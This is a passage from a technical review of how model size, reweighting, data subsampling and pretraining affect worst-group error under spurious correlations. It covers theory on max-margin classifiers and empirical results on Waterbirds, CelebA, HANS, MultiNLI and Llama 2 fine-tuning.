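The upper bound holds for at least one classifier of the first kind, and the lower bound holds for every classifier of the second kind. If $n_{\min}$ is small enough relative to $n$, a classifier that uses the spurious feature therefore has the smaller norm. A small model with $N=0$ has no noise numbers, so it cannot memorize. If it relied on the spurious feature, it would make large errors on the minority, and reweighting gives those errors a large weight in the loss, so it uses the core feature.

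### What Theorem 1 covers

The theorem extends this comparison from the two extreme kinds of classifier to all of them. Suppose that

$$p_{\text{maj}}\ge 1-\tfrac{1}{2001},\quad \sigma^2_{\text{core}}\ge 1,\quad \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}\le\frac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})},\quad \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\le\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2},\quad n_{\min}\ge 100$$

where $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the majority's share of the training set and $n_{\text{maj}}$ is its size. Then there is a number $N_0$ such that for every $N>N_0$, with high probability, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise numbers, the minimizer of the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below 1/4. This second bound takes $p_{\text{maj}}$ at exactly $1-1/2001$, a core variance of 1, a spurious feature with no noise, and a number of training examples that grows without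 limit.

The conditions are severe. The first requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, compared with 19 in Waterbirds. With 100 minority examples, the training set must therefore have at least 200,100 examples, and at that size the spurious variance can be at most about 0.004. The condition on $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ limits the length of the noise vectors, because longer ones make examples easier to memorize.

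The simulation fails three of the theorem's five conditions. Averaging over 100 dimensions gives a variance of 1 for the core feature and 0.01 for the spurious one, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the linear model with these values and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}=1$ behaves like the random-features model once both are overparameterized. That setting meets the conditions on the core variance and the minority count, but its majority share, spurious variance and noise variance lie outside the theorem's range. The theorem also compares only the two ends of the size range. It does not give a value for $N_0$ or describe the shape of the curve in between.

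### The cost of each route in the simulation

By a rough count, the same reasoning plausibly applies at the simulation's milder imbalance. Of the 3,000 examples, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorize the 300 in the minority, while an ideal classifier that relies on the core feature is wrong on 15.9% and must memorize about 476. If the groups were equal in size, the spurious classifier would have to memorize 1,500 examples and the core classifier still about 476, so the core classifier would memorize fewer. The two counts are equal when the majority makes up about 84% of the data.

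This is a heuristic and not a consequence of the theorem. It treats every memorized example as equally costly, whereas the real cost depends on how far each score has to move, and the constraint also forces a model to memorize examples that it labels correctly by too small a margin. The squared length of the weights is a better measure, and it is easy to work out in the idealized case where the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular with length 1 and the spurious number is exactly 1 or −1. With weight $\gamma$ on the spurious number, each majority score has to rise by $1-\gamma$ and each minority score by $1+\gamma$, so the total is

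$$\gamma^2+2700\,(1-\gamma)^2+300\,(1+\gamma)^2$$

which is smallest, at about 1,080, when $\gamma\approx0.8$. The equivalent sum for the core number, averaged over its noise, is smallest at about 1,390.

| Majority share | Memorized, spurious route | Memorized, core route | Squared weight, spurious route | Squared weight, core route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 476 | 1,080 | 1,390 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 476 | 3,000 | 1,390 |

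Both measures favour the spurious feature at 90% and the core feature at 50%. Neither accounts for a classifier that uses both features at once, as the max-margin classifier generally does.

The count also gives a rough estimate for noisier spurious features. If the spurious numbers were as noisy as the core numbers, a classifier that used them would mislabel about 680 training examples, compared with 476 for one that used the core numbers. The two classifiers would make equally many errors at a variance ratio of about 2. In the simulation, small models had an advantage only at ratios of 1 or more, so the count is approximate.

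### Why group weights stop mattering

Reweighting ought to make the spurious route expensive again, but for a linear model that can fit everything, it does not. Write $t$ for the overall scale of the classifier's weights and $m$ for an example's margin, its score in the direction of the correct label, when the weights have length 1. For a confident and correct prediction the logistic loss is about $e^{-tm}$. A group weight $v$ changes this to

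$$v\,e^{-tm}=e^{-t\left(m-\frac{\ln v}{t}\right)}$$

so the weight acts as if the example's margin were smaller by $(\ln v)/t$. Once the classifier separates the data, it can always lower the loss further by scaling its weights up, and $t$ grows without limit. Take the factor of 62 by which reweighting favours waterbirds on land over landbirds on land. Its logarithm is 4.1, so the shift in margin is 0.41 when $t$ is 10 and 0.004 when $t$ is 1,000. In the limit the smallest margin alone determines the solution, and the classifier is the same with group weights as without them. That is why the theorem's bound of 2/3 applies equally to reweighted training and to ERM.

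Discarding data does change the solution, because it removes constraints. With 150 examples from each of the simulation's four groups, a model that relies on the spurious feature must still memorize 300 of the 600 examples, but one that relies on the core feature must now memorize only about 95.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues give a different reason why discarding data helps max-margin classifiers, which does not involve spurious features. The position of a max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples on each side. A large group supplies more extreme examples than a small one, particularly when its distribution has heavy tails, and these push the boundary towards the small group. Discarding data until the groups are the same size restores the symmetry. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) reaches a related result for support vector machines,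 which are max-margin classifiers, in high dimensions. Overfitting shifts the scores of training examples away from the scores that new examples would get, and this distortion can be larger when there are fewer examples per dimension. Both classes share a single "overfitting budget", and the resulting shift in the boundary disproportionately harms the minority class. On either account, extra dimensions would hurt a small class even without a misleading background, so rarity alone could cause some of the harm attributed to spurious correlations.

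### Models that do not fit everything

Reweighted and ordinary training are equivalent only if the model separates its training data and trains for infinitely many steps. A strong penalty on large weights keeps the model from separating the data. In the simulation, a penalty of 0.1 lowered the error of large reweighted models, but a small model still did best. With a penalty of 10, larger models did better than smaller ones, at least among the sizes tried.

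What happens between a very small model and an interpolating one was the subject of work by Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*. Their data have two classes of unequal size and no spurious attribute, so the result concerns worst-class error, but it gives an explicit formula for the effect of size. Each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred at a distance $s$ from the origin, with the two centres on opposite sides. A linear classifier trains with squared loss on $n$ examples, and each example of the minority class, whose share is $\pi_+$, counts $\rho$ times. The relative size of the model is $\delta=d/n$, between 0 and 1. The weight that makes the two classes' errors equal is

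$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

where $\pi_-=1-\pi_+$. The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second is a correction that grows with $\delta$. Under the plausible assumption that extra weight on a class always lowers its error and raises the other's, this weight also minimizes the worst-class error. The table works out the formulas for a 10% minority and $s=2$. The last column gives the error after discarding majority examples until the classes are equal.

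| $d/n$ | Best minority weight | Worst-class error, weighting | Worst-class error, discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 11.7 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.10 | 17 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.15 | 33 | 7.3% | 17.9% |
| 0.19 | 161 | 9.8% | 34.4% |

Weighting gradually becomes less effective as $\delta$ grows. The best weight becomes infinite at $\delta=2\pi_+$, and beyond that no weight can balance the classes. In this example the threshold is $\delta=0.2$, where the model has only a fifth as many dimensions as there are examples.

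Discarding data is worse than weighting throughout this range, the reverse of the result for interpolating models. This is because a model that cannot fit every training example still responds to weights, so discarding examples only loses information. Stromberg and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-34 and refitted its output layer on a CelebA task in which 21% of the faces have straight hair. The best weight was larger when they refitted the layer on fewer examples, as the formula predicts.

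### Ordinary training of very wide models

Theorem 1 also applies to ERM, but it does not show how reliance on the spurious feature changes as a large model gets larger. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied this for models that predict a number instead of a class. They measured reliance by keeping an example's spurious part, replacing its core part with one from an unrelated example, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero for a model that ignores the spurious part.

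In their setting the label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. Linear regression with no penalty and enough data recovers that function and scores about zero. A penalty on large weights raises the score, because it makes the model spread its weights over both parts, until the penalty is so strong that all outputs shrink. The result about size concerns random-features models with far more features than training examples. Such a model makes nearly the same predictions as a penalized linear regression, with an effective penalty of

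$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

The input has $2d$ dimensions, $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ is the number of random features, and $\lambda$ is the actual penalty. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. When $\lambda=0$, the second term in the brackets disappears but the first remains, so a very wide model with no penalty relies on the spurious part as if it had a penalty.

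The number of random features $p$ no longer appears once the second term is gone, so reliance levels off when the model is wide enough for the result to apply. This agrees with the flat worst-group error of large ERM models in the 2020 experiments. More training data lowers the effective penalty, but more width does not. The penalty also depends on the activation function. With $d=400$ and $n=2{,}000$, the common tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious part, while a nearly linear activation gave 0.005 and almost no reliance.

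A penalty thus increases reliance on the spurious feature here, while a strong penalty helped the rare group in the 2020 experiments. The two results are compatible because the 2020 benefit appeared only with reweighting, where the penalty keeps the model from interpolating the training data and so lets the group weights affect what it learns.

### Networks that learn their own features

These results all concern linear classifiers on fixed features, and they treat the core and spurious features as equally easy to extract, differing only in noise. Sagawa and colleagues list equal ease of extraction among their simplifications and suggest that the harm could also arise because training avoids a core feature that is accurate but complex.

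*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for that situation. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value equals the label in all but a minority fraction $\lambda$ of examples. Ordinary SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network, with a fresh batch of examples at each step, so memorizing examples would not help the network.

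The network still relies on the third, spurious value. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, then after as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR on its own, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as $d$ grows. Early in training, the weights on the spurious value and on the XOR pattern both grow exponentially, but the spurious value's head start is about $\sqrt d$ times larger. Once the network labels the majority confidently, those examples have almost no loss and no longer push it towards the XOR rule. The minority examples still do, but they are too rare to make the network learn it.

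Reliance on a spurious feature therefore does not require memorization, so the argument about minimum-norm solutions cannot fully explain why networks fail on rare groups. The proof also does not explain why size would make the failure worse. It holds for every width from about $\log^5 d$ up to a power of $d$, so adding units within this range makes no difference in the limit. Slow learning of the core feature plausibly explains why ERM does badly at every size, and memorization plausibly explains why larger models lose the benefit of reweighting.

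The outcome is less bleak when the minority keeps a constant share of the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained small networks with $d=100$ and found that for a large enough $\lambda$ some units turned to the XOR pattern after about 500 steps. The network ended up with separate sets of units for the two features and eventually labelled both groups correctly. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the XOR weight grows at the rate

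$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority. The core feature thus emerges more than four times as slowly in the second case. A full proof for constant $\lambda$ does not yet exist.

### Whether the bias sits in the output layer

If a network learns the core feature, its errors on the rare group may come only from how the last layer combines the features. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argued for this view in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, against the idea that large models need a different kind of training. They trained networks on all the data with ERM, which gave poor worst-group error, and then tried two corrections. One was a form of last-layer retraining, for example on data with the dominant groups subsampled. The other kept the network unchanged and set a separate classification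 threshold for each value of the spurious attribute.

When Menon and colleagues mapped the trained networks' final features in two dimensions, the groups formed reasonably distinct clusters. The rare groups' output scores were shifted by a consistent amount, so examples with different labels were still distinguishable, but the usual threshold was in the wrong place. They report that both corrections were competitive with changing the training procedure and that, with a correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. In the 2021 abstract, they claim more cautiously that, in certain settings, the models' bias "can be restricted to their classification layers".

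This is less of a contradiction of Theorem 1 than it looks. In the theorem's setting the features are given, and the only thing that training can get wrong is the weight on each. When $N$ is very large, memorized noise has almost no effect on new examples, so the score of a new example is roughly

$$w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}\,a$$

Among examples with the same attribute, the second term is a constant. A separate threshold for each value of $a$ cancels it and leaves a classifier that depends only on the core number. If $w_{\text{core}}$ is positive and the core variance is 1, the error falls from at least 2/3 to 15.9% in every group, however small $w_{\text{core}}$ is. Correcting the output can therefore repair the harm in the theorem. Sagawa and colleagues took the harm to imply a tension between using a large model and using all the data, while Menon and colleagues held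 that one can do both and correct the output afterwards.

These corrections have limits. Separate thresholds require knowing the attribute of each new example, so for Waterbirds someone would have to identify the background before the classifier could label the bird. Retraining the output layer avoids this but usually needs some examples with group labels. Both corrections also need the network to contain the core feature. In the extreme case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse, the XOR pattern barely grows beyond its random starting value, so a new output layer could make little use of it. In their simulations with a larger minority, separate units do encode the pattern. The last layer's features may also be the wrong ones to use. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, question reusing them when test data differ from training data, and train classifiers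 on earlier layers instead.

### Size that adds information

In the memorization argument, a larger model has more ways to fit individual examples but no better information about the label. The extra noise numbers in Theorem 1 are defined to carry no information about the label. In the calculation by Stromberg and colleagues, adding dimensions doesn't change the distance between the classes. The same was true of the random features in the 2020 Waterbirds experiment.

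A larger pretrained network is different because its features may describe the bird better, which would correspond to a less noisy core feature in the simulation. If an ideal core classifier were wrong 5% of the time instead of 15.9%, a model relying on the core feature would have to memorize about 150 of the 3,000 examples, half as many as a model relying on the spurious feature. Relying on the core feature requires less memorization whenever this error rate is below 10%, the minority's share of the data. Better core features also help a model that does not interpolate the training data.

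Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that separates these influences. It expresses worst-group error in terms of how far apart the labels lie in the network's features, how far apart the attribute values lie, and how closely the classifier's weights align with each of these two directions of separation. Model size does not appear in the formula, so a larger model can change the error only by changing those quantities. Pretraining could move the labels farther apart while leaving the alignment poor. The memorization argument therefore gives no firm prediction for larger pretrained models, and it is consistent with the gains from pretrained size that Pham and colleagues found on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

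## Fine-tuning pretrained models of different sizes

Most people who build a classifier fine-tune a pretrained network on their own data. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers first compared how well pretrained networks of different sizes did on rare groups. These networks had fewer than a billion parameters and are now far behind the best available. The researchers mostly found that larger networks did better on the rare group, though the gain depended on the dataset and the pretraining data. More recent comparisons of fine-tuned language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, have given less consistent results.

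### Larger networks with the same pretraining

Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained versions of the networks they had trained from scratch, and added a series of VGG networks that varied in depth and a series of MobileNets that varied in width. All the image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the pretraining data stayed the same as size changed within each series.

Pham and colleagues found that worst-group error fell steadily on Waterbirds and MultiNLI as the pretrained networks grew, but barely changed on the two CelebA tasks, blond hair and lipstick. They quantify the gain only for Waterbirds, where a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error "by approximately 18.39%" compared with a ResNet-18. This could mean 18.39 percentage points or 18.39% of the ResNet-18's error, because they plot the two error rates without listing them.

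The paper lists a worst-group error of 60.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If the 18.39% fall is relative, it would be 11 points from that baseline, or about 7 points from the 40% that Sagawa's team measured with a ResNet-50. If it is in percentage points, it would be about 18 points. The gain from making the network eight times deeper was therefore probably between 7 and 18 points. Even 7 points is well above the sampling error of about 2 points for this group.

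One likely reason for the flat curves on blond hair is that few of the faces are blond, since LaBonte and colleagues found gains from size after balancing the labels. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) fine-tunes 78 image networks of many designs and sizes on the same task. Among the networks with the highest average accuracy, WGA stayed between 40% and 50% and was only weakly related to average accuracy. A ResNet-101 had the highest WGA, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%. A ConvNeXt-XLarge, several times larger, had a higher average accuracy (96.2%) but a lower WGA.

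The same study fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, and many had a WGA near 20% regardless of their average accuracy. All 78 used the same default training settings, which the paper describes as suboptimal for some of the vision transformers (networks that split an image into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others). Some of the low scores may therefore come from the settings rather than model size.

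### Size and the amount of pretraining data

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, varied network size and pretraining data together. Their transformers came in three sizes (tiny, small and base) that differ in width but all have 12 layers. They also used three convolutional networks from the BiT (Big Transfer) family. R50x1 has the layout of a ResNet-50, R101x1 has about twice as many layers, and R50x3 is three times as wide as R50x1.

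Ghosal and colleagues used two versions of each network, one pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and the other on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images by their count). The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k are called DeiT and those pretrained on ImageNet-21k are called ViT, but they have the same architecture. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned every network with ERM on Waterbirds and on a CelebA task with grey hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. The table gives the WGAs in percent.

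| Network | Parameters | Waterbirds, ImageNet-21k | Waterbirds, ImageNet-1k | Grey hair, ImageNet-21k | Grey hair, ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6M | 71.7 | 41.8 | 88.6 | 85.7 |
| Transformer, small | 21.8M | 85.5 | 46.7 | 91.5 | 87.1 |
| Transformer, base | 86.1M | 89.3 | 44.6 | 94.1 | 88.0 |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5M | 75.1 | 63.5 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5M | 77.5 | 64.9 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
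| BiT R50x3 | 211M | 80.5 | 60.3 | 89.8 | 88.3 |

On Waterbirds, going from the tiny to the base transformer raised worst-group accuracy by 17.6 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21k but only 2.8 after ImageNet-1k, where the small transformer did best. Going from the smallest to the largest BiT network raised it by 5.4 points after ImageNet-21k and lowered it by 3.2 after ImageNet-1k. In these results, size clearly helped only after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset. The larger dataset also helped larger networks more, adding 30 points for the tiny transformer and 45 for the base one, and 12 for the smallest BiT network and 20 for the largest.

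The BiT networks also give a rough comparison of depth and width. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, doubling the depth raised accuracy by 2.4 points and tripling the width raised it by 5.4. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, doubling the depth raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but tripling the width lowered it by 3.2. The wide network has nine times as many parameters as the R50x1 and the deep one less than twice as many, so these results don't show whether added depth or added width helps more per parameter.

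Several details weaken the transformer result. The tiny ViT did not fit the training data, where its WGA was 81.6%, while the two larger ViTs reached 100%. The 13.8-point gain from the tiny to the small ViT therefore spans the interpolation threshold. WGA fell at this threshold in the 2020 experiments with reweighting, but rose here, with pretrained features and ERM. The gain between the two ViTs that fit the data is 3.8 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.0 points over three runs.

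The base ViT also had 2,000 fine-tuning steps, while the smaller ones had 1,000. This difference probably matters little, because 1,000 steps of 512 images are about 107 passes through Waterbirds, and the small ViT's accuracy on minority examples stopped rising after about 50 passes.

The ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k models also differ in more than the number of pretraining images. DeiT training used different data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so the transformer columns do not isolate the effect of data. ImageNet-21k also has many more categories, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* notes that these include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. A network that has learned to recognize those birds in pretraining has much less to learn from the 56 waterbirds on land.

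*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* also tests this directly, by refitting only the output layer on balanced data before and after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k) reached a WGA of 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after. This network's WGA on Waterbirds therefore mostly reflects features learned in pretraining.

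To measure reliance on the background more directly, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto both a land and a water background and counted how often a network that was right on one image gave the same label to the other. The tiny, small and base ViTs did so for 77.6%, 93.3% and 93.9% of pairs. From small to base, this agreement rose by only 0.6 points while WGA rose by 3.8, which suggests the base network was mainly better at telling the birds apart. The test used 11,788 pairs, one for every image in the bird collection, so it probably included birds from the training set, and agreement on new birds may be lower. All three DeiT networks had agreement of 71% to 74%, so after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, model size barely changed reliance on the background.

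Pham and colleagues found steady gains on Waterbirds from larger ResNets and VGG networks pretrained only on ImageNet, so the claim that size helps only with enough pretraining data does not hold for every ImageNet-trained network. Their ResNet series starts with a ResNet-18, smaller than any of the BiT networks, and they trained for 100 epochs, about twice as long as the BiT networks. Either difference could explain why their results disagree with the BiT results.

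On grey hair, all the differences are smaller, and WGA is above 84% for every network. Increasing model size raised WGA by 5.5 points for the ViTs, although the tiny ViT had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs and the paper lists its score elsewhere as 84.6%. The gain was 2.3 points for the DeiTs. Larger BiTs gained 2.1 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21k but lost 2.6 points after ImageNet-1k, the same change of sign as on Waterbirds. The smallest BiT scored 3.2 points higher with ImageNet-1k than with ImageNet-21k. The advantage of ImageNet-21k is thus much smaller on a task about hair than on one about birds, which fits the idea that the content of the pretraining data matters as well as its quantity.

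### Learning from a few counterexamples

A larger pretrained network might do better on a rare group because it already learned the right rule during pretraining, or because it can learn the rule from fewer examples during fine-tuning. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish between these explanations on text tasks in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*.

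Their main test was HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). As in MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. In MultiNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow, but HANS has many pairs for which that shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although the first sentence contains every word of the second.

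The other test, PAWS, has 677 pairs of questions, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. The training set consists of question pairs from the website Quora, where pairs with the same words are usually paraphrases. PAWS includes pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning. In one such pair, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the second is whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart.

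Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base (110 million parameters), BERT large (340 million) and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16. They averaged the results over five runs of each model.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, trained from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
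| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

HANS accuracy is an average over all pairs, not a worst-group accuracy. The second sentence follows from the first in half the pairs, so a model that relied entirely on word overlap would score 50%, and the model trained from scratch scored close to that. If a model's overall accuracy is $a$, its accuracy on the harder half is between $2a-1$ and $a$. This range is 25% to 62.5% for BERT base and 54% to 77% for RoBERTa large. HANS sentences also come from a handful of templates and differ from MultiNLI sentences in more than the reliability of the shortcut.

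Larger models and more pretraining data both helped on HANS. Size helped more with less pretraining data, the opposite of the image results. Going from base to large added 8.9 points for BERT but only 3.0 for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text. This may be because 16 gigabytes of text was already enough for a larger model to benefit, while 1.3 million images was not enough for a transformer. On PAWS, the five scores range from 36% to 43% with no trend, and the model trained from scratch did better than three of the pretrained ones.

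The HANS gains came from a small number of training examples. In the hard HANS pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, but the second does not follow from the first. Tu and colleagues found 727 similar pairs among the 393,000 training pairs in MultiNLI (0.2%), and these act as a minority group. To see how much the models relied on such pairs, Tu and colleagues took all the training pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, and removed those with the most word overlap before fine-tuning.

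Removing more of these pairs lowered HANS accuracy for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed, about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than a model trained from scratch. RoBERTa large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change HANS accuracy.

Pretraining had therefore let these models learn from a small number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, but without those they still relied on word overlap. A model that already represents who did what to whom needs only a few hundred counterexamples to learn that word order matters. A model trained from scratch would have to learn sentence structure from the same examples, and memorizing them is easier.

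Ghosal and colleagues found something similar with images. They removed waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set, down to about 5 of the original 56, and fine-tuned the small ViT and the smallest BiT network on what was left. WGA fell steadily for both, but more slowly for the ViT. The BiT network was close to random guessing with 90% of these images removed.

The same mechanism may explain the PAWS results. The Quora training set has only 247 pairs of the PAWS kind, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and are grammatically more complex. Regardless of model size, a few hundred counterexamples can be enough to learn a simple rule but far too few to learn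 a subtle one.

Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT base's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stopped improving after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier work with shorter fine-tuning had measured 53.8% on HANS for the same model, 8.7 points below the result of Tu and colleagues. Longer training thus improved HANS accuracy about as much as tripling the number of parameters. A comparison of model sizes that stops training each model when average accuracy levels off may therefore measure both how quickly and how well each size learns the rare examples.

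### Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI

HANS measures performance on the rare group only indirectly, but *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports actual worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. BERT base reached 66.1% and BERT large 70.6%. DeBERTa, a later family of language models from Microsoft, reached 80.4% at its base size and 81.2% at its large size. A BERT base trained from scratch reached 26.0%.

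Going from base to large again helped the older family more, adding 4.5 points for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa. The rarest test group has 886 pairs, so its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and the DeBERTa difference could easily be noise. Changing from BERT to DeBERTa at the same size added 14.3 points for base and 10.6 for large, more than the larger size added in either family. Negation words explain little of the failure on this dataset, so these gains may mostly reflect better reading comprehension in general.

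Refitting the output layer on balanced data shows how much of this the models had learned before fine-tuning. With pretrained weights unchanged, WGA was 37.4% for BERT base and 34.4% for BERT large. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI before refitting raised it to 73.8% and 76.6%. BERT large therefore gained its advantage during fine-tuning, which agrees with Tu and colleagues' account. By contrast, the ConvNeXt had learned nearly everything useful for Waterbirds in pretraining.

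### Training data with no counterexamples

Despite what the removal experiments might suggest, results with newer image networks show that a pretrained model can do well without counterexamples if pretraining has made the core feature easy enough to use. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, trained linear probes on frozen features from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learned from images without labels. The table gives results for the four sizes. In the cat-and-dog task, every training photograph shows a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and the test set reverses this. The animal task has eight species, and its test photographs show each species against backgrounds it does not appear with in training. For this task, the table gives the lowest accuracy on any species.

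| Task | 21M | 86M | 300M | 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, WGA | 72.7% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Cats and dogs, WGA | 56.0% | 68.2% | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| Eight animals, worst species | 63.2% | 70.3% | 75.9% | 75.9% |

A classifier that used only the location would get every cat and dog in the test set wrong, and nothing in the training data penalizes using location alone. The probes did better than such a classifier at every size, and WGA rose by more than 20 points between the smallest network and the 300-million-parameter one. A linear probe gives weight to every feature that helps separate the labels, and cats and dogs are very distinct in the features of a large pretrained network. The rule that HANS tests is about sentence structure and was apparently less readily usable in BERT. Above 300 million parameters, increasing size made no difference on the animal task and lowered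 WGA by 2.4 points on cats and dogs.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar result on Waterbirds-100%, a version of the dataset in which the background matches the bird in every training image. It tests the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two model families pretrained on image-caption pairs. It uses a method for making the features less sensitive to the background, so the numbers do not describe ordinary fine-tuning. WGA rose from 90.6% to 94.0% from the smallest to the largest CLIP encoder, and from 92.4% to 95.6% for SigLIP 2. Most of the increase came in the first of the two steps up in size.

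Higher image resolution can partly substitute for a larger network. When Rammohan and colleagues enlarged the Waterbirds images from 224 to 518 pixels on each side, the 21-million-parameter network's WGA rose from 72.7% to 81.6%, close to the 84.0% of a network four times its size at 224 pixels. The enlarged images contain no new detail, so the gain presumably comes from dividing the same bird into more patches.

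Larger networks in the self-supervised families, which learn from images without labels or captions, also put less of their attention on the main object, a disadvantage that does not show up in the WGAs of whole-image probes. Rammohan and colleagues found this in the attention maps of the last layer, which indicate how much each patch contributes to the network's summary of the image. On Waterbirds, a 21-million-parameter network from the newer DINOv3 family put 76.7% of its attention inside the box around the bird, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one put only 57.7% there. Networks that learned from captions did not show this trend.

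Rammohan and colleagues tested whether it matters for accuracy by using one DINOv2 network to choose where to crop the image and another to turn the crop into features. Each WGA below comes from a probe on the features of one small crop from each Waterbirds image.

| Network that varies | 21M | 86M | 300M | 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the crop (1.1B network supplies features) | 94.4% | 93.5% | 86.0% | 89.9% |
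| Supplies features (21M network chooses the crop) | 80.4% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 94.4% |

Larger networks were better at recognizing the bird but mostly worse at finding it. On whole images, the better recognition outweighed the weaker focus, so WGA still rose with size. Waterbirds exaggerates the value of cropping because most of its birds are near the centre. Cropping the centre of each image gave the largest network 94.9%, slightly more than the 94.4% with attention. The cat-and-dog task showed the same general pattern with smaller differences.

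### Language models with billions of parameters

BERT large is much smaller than the language models that people now fine-tune. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They planted spurious cues in datasets of restaurant reviews, short comments labelled by emotion, and beer reviews. In the simplest case, they inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews more often as the star rating rose, from never at one star to always at five. They tested each fine-tuned model on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed, where a model that relied on the cue would do worse.

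They scored the models by macro F1, a per-label measure of correct and missed predictions, averaged over the labels. The table gives the drop in macro F1 between the two test sets, with BERT base for comparison. A smaller drop is better.

| Dataset | Spurious cue | BERT base | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | the word "honestly" | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 |
| Yelp | formal or casual style | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
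| Yelp | style of a famous author | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 |
| Emotions | the word "honestly" | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.110 |
| Emotions | synonyms of "honestly" | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.023 |
| Emotions | style of a famous author | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 |
| Beer | opinion on the aroma | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.089 |

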